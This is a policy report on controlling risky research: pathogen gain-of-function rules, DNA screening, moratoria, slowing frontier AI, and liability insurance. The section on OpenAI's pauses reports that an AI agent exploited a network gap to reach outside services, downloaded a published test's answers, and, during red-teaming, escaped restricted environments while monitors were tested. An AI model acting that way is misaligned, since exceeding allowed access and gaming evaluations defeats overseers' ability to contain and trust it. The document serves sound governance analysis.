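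Biosafety committees considered whether a laboratory could do an experiment safely, and select agent inspectors checked who had access to the pathogen, but no one was responsible for deciding whether the experiment was worth the risk.

### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The natural virus rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Research that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties is called gain-of-function research, and experiments like these are the disputed kind.

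Officials did not seriously debate the danger until the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011, a federal advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full. By then the viruses were in freezers, so censoring the papers would have done nothing to prevent an accident. A useful review would have had to happen before anyone paid for the work.

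The US government spent the next twelve years moving its reviews to that earlier stage:

- **March 2012:** agencies had to review research on listed pathogens that others could misuse. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that they could classify a project as secret or end its funding if milder measures were not enough.
- **February 2013:** new funding conditions covered H5N1 and 14 other agents. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, called them a direct response to the controversy.
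- **September 2014:** the government published a policy that would require federally funded scientists working on 15 dangerous pathogens to alert their institutions to potential misuse. It was due to take effect the following year, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* explains.
- **December 2017:** the health department began to review, before funding, any project likely to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. This ended a funding pause that had begun in 2014.
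- **May 2024:** the White House merged these rules and extended them to more experiments.

Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of American policy, gave its 2024 version an A minus. He found it much clearer but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), researchers whose work might fall under the rules described the reviews as slow, opaque and restrictive.

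### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published the best-known estimate in 2014. They started from American records of level 3 laboratories, where workers had caught four infections from select agents in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. Models of influenza suggested that if one worker caught a virus that spreads easily between people, there was a 5 to 60 per cent chance of an outbreak nobody could stop. Multiplying the two gives:

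- low estimate: 0.002 × 0.05 = 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year
- high estimate: 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 1 in 800 per laboratory-year, which they rounded to 1 in 1,000

They then allowed for how many people a pandemic might kill, and estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Their lower probability happens to equal the NRC's limit on core damage. But core damage may harm nobody outside the plant, whereas the pandemic in this estimate would kill at least 20 million people. If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance of a pandemic would be between 1 and 10 per cent.

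Fouchier replied in 2015 that these records came from laboratories unlike his own. His laboratory had extra containment, vaccinated staff, and antiviral drugs and isolation ready for anyone exposed. He lowered his risk estimate for each precaution and concluded that his work would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least three million.

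Most of this gap comes from Fouchier treating the precautions as independent. A worker who does not notice an exposure will neither take the drugs nor go into isolation. Nobody has enough data on such failures to settle the matter. Ord and colleagues' formula also applies here. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong, and the risk would then be Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, or 3,300 times his estimate.

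Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain. It relies on only four infections, none from a modified influenza virus, and Fouchier was right that the best laboratories should do better than average. But the estimate also leaves out theft, misuse of published results, and leaks that do not begin with an infected worker, like the one at Pirbright. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that NIH hired to study the question, mostly compared the risks of different experiments because the data on human error in laboratories were so poor. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is the more sensible starting point for assessing an experiment that could start a pandemic, because it is based on actual accidents.

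Supporters of the research argue that natural mutation constantly produces greater dangers than the experiments do. In 1997, for example, a natural mutation allowed H5N1 to pass directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong, where officials stopped the outbreak by killing every chicken in the territory's farms and markets. If scientists knew in advance which changes to look for, they might recognise a dangerous strain sooner and prepare vaccines. The infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi calls such studies a "primary defense" in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026).

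The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts, and found that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It found no broad agreement on how far the research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. This is a weak record for the riskiest experiments. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures, such a project would have to save about 2,000 lives a year to offset the deaths it would be expected to cause. Much other research on pathogens carries far less risk and needs no such justification.

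### The policy of July 2026

The Trump administration suspended the 2024 rules before they took effect, according to Reason (2025). In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready. The order set a 120-day deadline for that policy, but officials took more than 14 months.

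The result, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine
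3. helping the agent resist drugs or other measures, or avoid detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as more patients than hospitals can handle or serious losses in farming. The earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, whereas the ban covers any biological agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomed the change because no list can cover everything that biologists might do. He concluded that the government would no longer fund experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

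A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes but is not intended to. Agencies may fund it only after an outside review, which works like this:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five scientific experts with no stake in the project.
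3. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency checks the researcher's statement.
4. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. The plan must include any necessary changes to the experiments.
5. A single review body for the whole government studies these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Emergency and national security projects can get an answer within 30.
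6. The agency makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Institutions must also train their researchers every year and report any such work they do with private money.

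An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a law firm article on Mondaq, warns that a false statement could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from fraud. These penalties are severe for a university and should make researchers take the statements seriously.

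But the penalties also cover failure to recognise research that turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous, which could be an honest mistake. A biologist who notices a worrying result late so has some reason to keep quiet about it. NASA's aviation scheme, by contrast, gets pilots to report honest mistakes by protecting them from punishment.

Little of this system was visibly in place by early December 2026.

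| Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review body | 18 October 2026 | No public sign of it |
| Agencies issue guidance and officials list the foreign entities that cannot take part | 17 November 2026 | No public sign of either |
| Institutions set up committees and start training | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that projects flagged under the 2025 order will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused in September. Pausing the whole group is a safe default while officials are late, but it also stops the harmless projects.

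### Too strict and too lax

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as "a single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

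The policy's wording supports Lipsitch. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but lets research with the "potential" for one go to review, and it defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by experts. It gives no number for either term. One reviewer might call a 5 per cent chance substantial and another might call it only non-trivial, so of two identical projects, one could be banned and the other sent to review.

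The list of outcomes is also very broad. To test treatments, biologists often adapt a human virus to infect mice, which changes the range of hosts it can infect. Whether the government bans such work depends almost entirely on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's Allen Segal argues for spending more on safe facilities and training instead of banning research that helps detect and treat disease.

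The policy could be too lax because it relies on researchers to classify their own projects, and grant applicants have a reason to classify theirs as harmless. Funding agencies must check every classification, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "harmless" ones each year. These checks are useful only if the people doing them know the subject well enough to disagree with the applicant.

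The "independent third-party review body" is also less independent than its name implies. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, its members will include government officials, and it can only make recommendations. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, high-risk projects would need such a board's approval to receive federal funding. This would separate the promotion of research from its regulation, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974. The bill reached the full Senate in September 2025 but has not become law.

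The largest gap is private research. A company or foundation that takes no federal money can do any of the banned experiments, provided it obeys other laws such as the select agent rules. The policy strongly encourages such organizations to adopt similar reviews but does not require them to, and warns that refusing might count against them if they apply for federal funds. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work would take a new law. The danger from a virus does not depend on who paid for the research, so a rule that covers only federal grants would be inadequate even if everyone followed it.

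Work done purely on computers is mostly exempt too. Biologists can design new biological agents with software, and the policy applies only once they propose to make one. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, but the study shows that design is becoming easier. Making a real virus from such a design still requires the DNA.

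### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous project regardless of who funds it. A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, and has staff examine any worrying match. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. The supplier might fill an order for a vaccine laboratory but refuse to send the same material to a private address.

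Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise the framework, and they missed that deadline as well. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other technology leaders and scientists asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes their warning that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons from people who want them.

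The strength of that effect is uncertain. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists an analysis of a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI models often gave novices wrong advice, but AI has improved a great deal since then. Screening would be worthwhile even if AI couldn't give novices the knowledge they lack, because some people already have the skills.

The same bulletin lists a *Science* report from November 2026 that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA and that biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise". Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

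Compulsory rules matter because screening costs money. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster, so suppliers that screen lose business unless the law requires all of them to do it. The software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported a flaw in widely used screening programs. They had looked for weaknesses deliberately and told the suppliers before anyone was known to have exploited the flaw, and the companies had issued fixes before the paper appeared.

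## Moratoria, pauses and bans

Reviewers and DNA suppliers stop dangerous projects one at a time. A moratorium stops a whole line of work at once, usually until stated conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end. Either kind of halt has five parts:

- a trigger, such as an accident, a test result or a warning
- a scope, meaning the activities that must stop
- the people who must obey
- a way to check that they do
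- an exit, meaning the conditions under which work may resume

People who agree to a pause often neglect to plan how it will end. In 2012, during a dispute over experiments with airborne H5N1, influenza researchers agreed to stop the experiments for 60 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) recounts. They set a date for resuming but no condition. When the 60 days ended, governments were still working out the safety rules, and the pause lasted about a year.

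### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

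In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses. They urged caution with other animal DNA but asked for no limits on the rest of genetics. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so biologists knew roughly how long they would have to wait. The request had no legal force and nobody checked whether laboratories followed it, but they appear to have done so.

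About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to replace the halt with graded rules, under which more dangerous experiments needed stronger containment. Besides sealed rooms and cabinets, they wanted biologists to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals missing from the human gut. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, remained banned. NIH based its 1976 guidelines on these ideas and loosened them over the next few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

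Critics objected to how the scientists had framed the question. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the conference decided how to do the experiments safely, but not whether to do them. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use the new methods. Nearly everyone involved in the decisions worked in or close to the field. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt.

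The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since four days would hardly have been enough to settle the whole future of genetics. The choice of participants is harder to defend, because outsiders could evidently understand the question and reach a sensible answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents heard evidence. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

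### The 2014 funding pause

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it admitted sending another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread between mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants or private money to stop voluntarily. Officials could check compliance fairly easily by reading grant applications, but the pause did not bind researchers who could work without federal funds.

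The pause proved too broad. It stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers needed to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test treatments.

The pause ended after three years, when the health department introduced a review of the riskiest proposals. Unlike earlier conditions, the review was not limited to a short list of agents, but by early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. In 2018 it approved new work by the Fouchier and Kawaoka groups, whose experiments had started the dispute, and the public learned of this only when the journal *Science* reported it the following year. The pause gave officials time to write a procedure but did not settle the dispute over how likely a pandemic starting in a laboratory was.

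### Mirror bacteria

A halt on developing mirror bacteria would have to begin before anyone had made one. Proteins in known life consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its own molecules would work together normally, but they would fit poorly with those of other organisms.

Mirror bacteria could defeat the immune system in two ways. Immune cells recognise many bacteria by the shape of their surface molecules, and the mirror versions of these molecules have the wrong shape. Enzymes in the body also cut up a microbe's proteins so that immune cells can display the pieces and direct an attack, but these enzymes mostly cannot cut mirror proteins. An infected person might therefore mount only a weak response while the bacteria multiplied.

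Natural enemies might also fail to control mirror bacteria. A virus that infects bacteria must get the cell to copy its genes, but a mirror cell could not read them. Microbes that eat bacteria might swallow a mirror one without being able to digest it. Food would limit mirror bacteria somewhat, because most natural sugars have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

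In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through whole ecosystems. Several of the scientists had once hoped to make such cells. The group argued that nobody should create mirror life without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025).

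Other scientists are less convinced. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop from September 2025 at which Karl Thompson said significant evidence about the threat was missing. Romy Chakraborty thought it premature to choose measures against it, and Nicholas Adams suggested natural barriers might stop anyone from making a living mirror cell. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror proteins, but testing whether a complete mirror bacterium can survive in soil would require making one.

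The doubts matter less than usual because the world would lose little by forgoing mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make them without mirror bacteria. Making the bacteria would also be expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues think $500 million to $1 billion might produce one in under ten years. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning thought doing so within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which the Congressional Research Service says cost nearly $3.8 billion.

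Funders can do a lot to prevent the creation of mirror organisms by refusing to pay for it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design and build mirror cells. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research now bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Cuéllar and colleagues want public and private funders everywhere to make the same commitment, because a researcher refused by one funder can otherwise go to another. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

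RAND's strategy goes furthest. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments cannot wait and adapt, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They advise the United States to:

- promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so
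- start building shared restraint with China and other scientific powers now
- keep its own research open, since secrecy would not work and would breed suspicion
- pursue laws and treaties at the same time, because both take years

A unilateral promise not to create mirror bacteria is reasonable because a second mirror bacterium would give no protection against the first and could infect the people who made it. Nuclear weapons are different, since a country that built them could hope to deter a rival that had them.

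It is hard to decide how much work on mirror cells a ban should cover. Andrew Ellington told the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a sensible red line. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins, perhaps including those needed to build more mirror ribosomes. Joel Schneider replied that big technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. Banning the ribosome could also block a cheaper way to make long mirror proteins for medicine, but banning only the finished cell would let researchers complete every step except the last. Scientists met in Manchester in September 2025 to discuss where the limit should be, but did not settle the question.

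### Calls to slow frontier AI

An open letter in March 2023 asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company did. Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that a developer pause if its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and alert other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

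In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that its model was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

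On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives signed it too, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The statement requests American support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

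Calling for the ability to slow or stop a technology's development, before deciding whether to use it, is easier to defend than calling for a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that anyone who admits there are realistic cases in which humanity would survive only by slowing down should want to be able to do so. But whoever controls that ability could use it against a competitor.

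Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. In 2023 he had seen little point in one because the models of the time could not carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making models safe (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Amodei attributed the change to AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

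OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but not yet the details. The proposal was modest. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Amodei's assurance that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to only one of the plan's three steps without waiting for others to act, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. That step makes a future slowdown easier to check but does not itself slow development. Two months later, Amodei proposed legislation to bind all the leading companies.

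### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had meanwhile stopped some of its work twice. After the Hugging Face incident, it blocked its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then restored these uses one by one. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached its safety policy's "Critical" level for hacking. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for a total of two weeks. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

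Besides tightening isolation, OpenAI changed what triggers a pause. When a monitor raises a serious alarm, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is a better rule than waiting for proof of danger, because it calls for a stop even when the danger is uncertain. However, monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

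No one else had to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

The September pause followed the incident in which an agent used a gap in the network settings to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI had asked it to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. The search tool gave useless results, so the agent tried to reach other search engines and failed. It then guessed that the question came from a published test and downloaded the test's data from the stored copy to look for the answer.

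In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. After stopping the run, the company paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, resuming would require proof that the gap was closed and further attempts to break the system. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model from the stopped run, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

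The company then had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. It had kept a few internet connections for tasks such as logging and checking passwords, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. Agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed work on 1 October without live internet access during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

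The halt was well designed in several respects, with a clear trigger, a broad scope and an exit that depended on evidence. The attacks also revealed faults that would have been easy to miss if training had continued. But OpenAI chose the conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review but had not verified the fixes for them.

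### When halts hold

These halts differ in how many people had to stop, how much they gave up and how easily others could see a breach.

| Halt | Who had to stop | What they gave up | Could outsiders see a breach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of laboratories | About seven months of certain experiments | Usually, since biologists publish their results | Held |
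| Pathogen funding, 2014 | Researchers with US grants | Up to three years on 21 projects | The funder could, through grant reports | Held, with ten exemptions |
| Mirror bacteria | Every laboratory able to try | Little, since chemists can make the useful molecules | Probably while the work needs a large team | Nobody has made one |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | One company | Two weeks, then 11 days | Only with the company's help | Held, by the company's account |
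| General AI slowdown | Rival companies in several countries | Possibly huge profits and military advantage | Partly | Not started |

There are too few cases to prove which of these conditions matters most, but how much people have to give up seems to matter a good deal. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 expected to resume them within a year. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, so a long slowdown would cost far more people far more money. Mirror bacteria are the most promising case for a permanent ban, though they will become less promising as the tools get cheaper and smaller teams can try to make them.

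Training a frontier AI model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the computers inside are doing. Checking this across borders is a problem for treaties.

Whether a pause comes before or after an accident matters most when the first accident could be a global catastrophe. Laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause, and OpenAI acted after its models had broken into other companies. The 1974 letter and the warning about mirror bacteria came before any known harm, because scientists found the argument convincing enough. Scientists gave up little in either case, so these two cases are weak evidence that an argument alone would persuade companies to give up large profits.

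### If rivals continue

The most common objection to a halt is that it handicaps only those who obey it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a moratorium on mirror life research in one country may send its scientists to another. American AI companies fear losing their lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up. Competition authorities might also treat an agreement among American companies to slow down as collusion. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urging the companies to work together anyway. State lawmakers cannot guarantee, however, that federal authorities would allow it.

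The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to draw on. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American advances. But a US slowdown would not stop them from catching up, so the argument supports a limited slowdown better than an indefinite one.

Companies could also make restraint conditional on what their competitors do. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another company caught up. Each side would risk little, because it could resume as soon as the other did. But a company could keep training in secret, so this kind of truce would limit releases, which are public, more reliably than development.

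### Defining what must stop

A ban also needs a definition that people can apply. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that this is a problem for proposals to halt "self-improving AI". Developers already use AI to write code for training the next model. Lorica asks whether that counts as self-improvement or whether an agent must run the experiments and pick the best results, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without an answer.

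The history of recombinant DNA suggests a way round this. Berg and his colleagues named two kinds of experiment that any biologist could recognise, instead of trying to define dangerous genetic engineering. AI developers can write similar rules. OpenAI's monitoring requirement already covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a named level of capability. Lorica finds it more practical to require companies to test a model before using it to develop its successor, but asks who would set the standard and doubts that a company's own judgement would be enough.

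Lists of restricted methods go out of date. The 1974 list had to last only until a conference the following winter, while a list for AI would have to keep up with methods that change every few months. A limit on capability lasts longer, but developers can measure a model's capabilities only after at least partly training it. A workable rule would probably combine the two, with tests at set points during training and a named body that can add methods to the list without a new law.

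## Liability and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers have to define a dangerous activity before they can ban it. Liability avoids much of that difficulty, because a company can choose its own methods but has to pay for the harm they cause.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, preventing $2 million of expected harm a year. If the company has to pay damages, it saves money by buying the safeguard, even if no official knows the safeguard exists. The company has no financial reason to buy it when the victims bear the harm.

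Courts mainly use two rules to decide when a company must pay. Under negligence, victims have to prove the company failed to take reasonable care, which in American courts often means it skipped a precaution worth more than it cost. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives as examples blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

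Both rules would lead the company to buy the safeguard, but they treat the remaining 1 per cent chance of an accident differently. Under negligence, a careful company owes its victims nothing, so it can ignore the remaining $2 million a year of expected harm when it decides whether to run the business. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer paper by Weil, explains that current American law does not treat declining to build an AI system as a reasonable precaution. Negligence also gives companies little reason to invent better safeguards, since reasonable care requires only established ones, and this is a serious weakness for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

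Negligence can also be very hard to prove. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives the example of the foot-and-mouth virus that leaked from Pirbright. The authorities could not seek damages because they could not show that any one party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

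### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Even strict liability works only if the company can pay. Imagine a firm worth $1 trillion whose product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm:

- expected harm to everyone: 1/1,000 × $100 trillion = $100 billion
- the firm's expected loss: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The firm would lose money by spending $2 billion to remove the danger, even though removing it would be worth fifty times that to the world. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect. Its shareholders are also protected, because they can lose only what they invested. An opinion piece in Common Dreams in October 2026 argued that this protection makes sense only when someone can pay for the harm afterwards.

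If a firm caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue it or hear the case. The people running the firm would still want to prevent extinction for their own survival, but the threat of liability would not add to that motive.

Competition makes this worse. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Compulsory insurance could correct some of this optimism by replacing a remote, uncertain loss with an annual premium.

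### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power has the longest record with this approach. In the 1950s, insurers thought the possible losses from a reactor accident were too large and too hard to model. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure there would be money for victims. The Act was also meant to remove a barrier to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

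The Act channels liability to the reactor's owner. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the owner still pays the public's claims. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so the result is close to strict liability. The money comes in layers, whose current sizes the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

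| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | about $750 million |
| Above the cap of $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not fixed |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the first layer. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims of a very large accident might wait almost seven years for the full amount.

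The first layer worked well at Three Mile Island. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has used up the first layer, so the second remains untested.

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. The Fukushima accident did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry's liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

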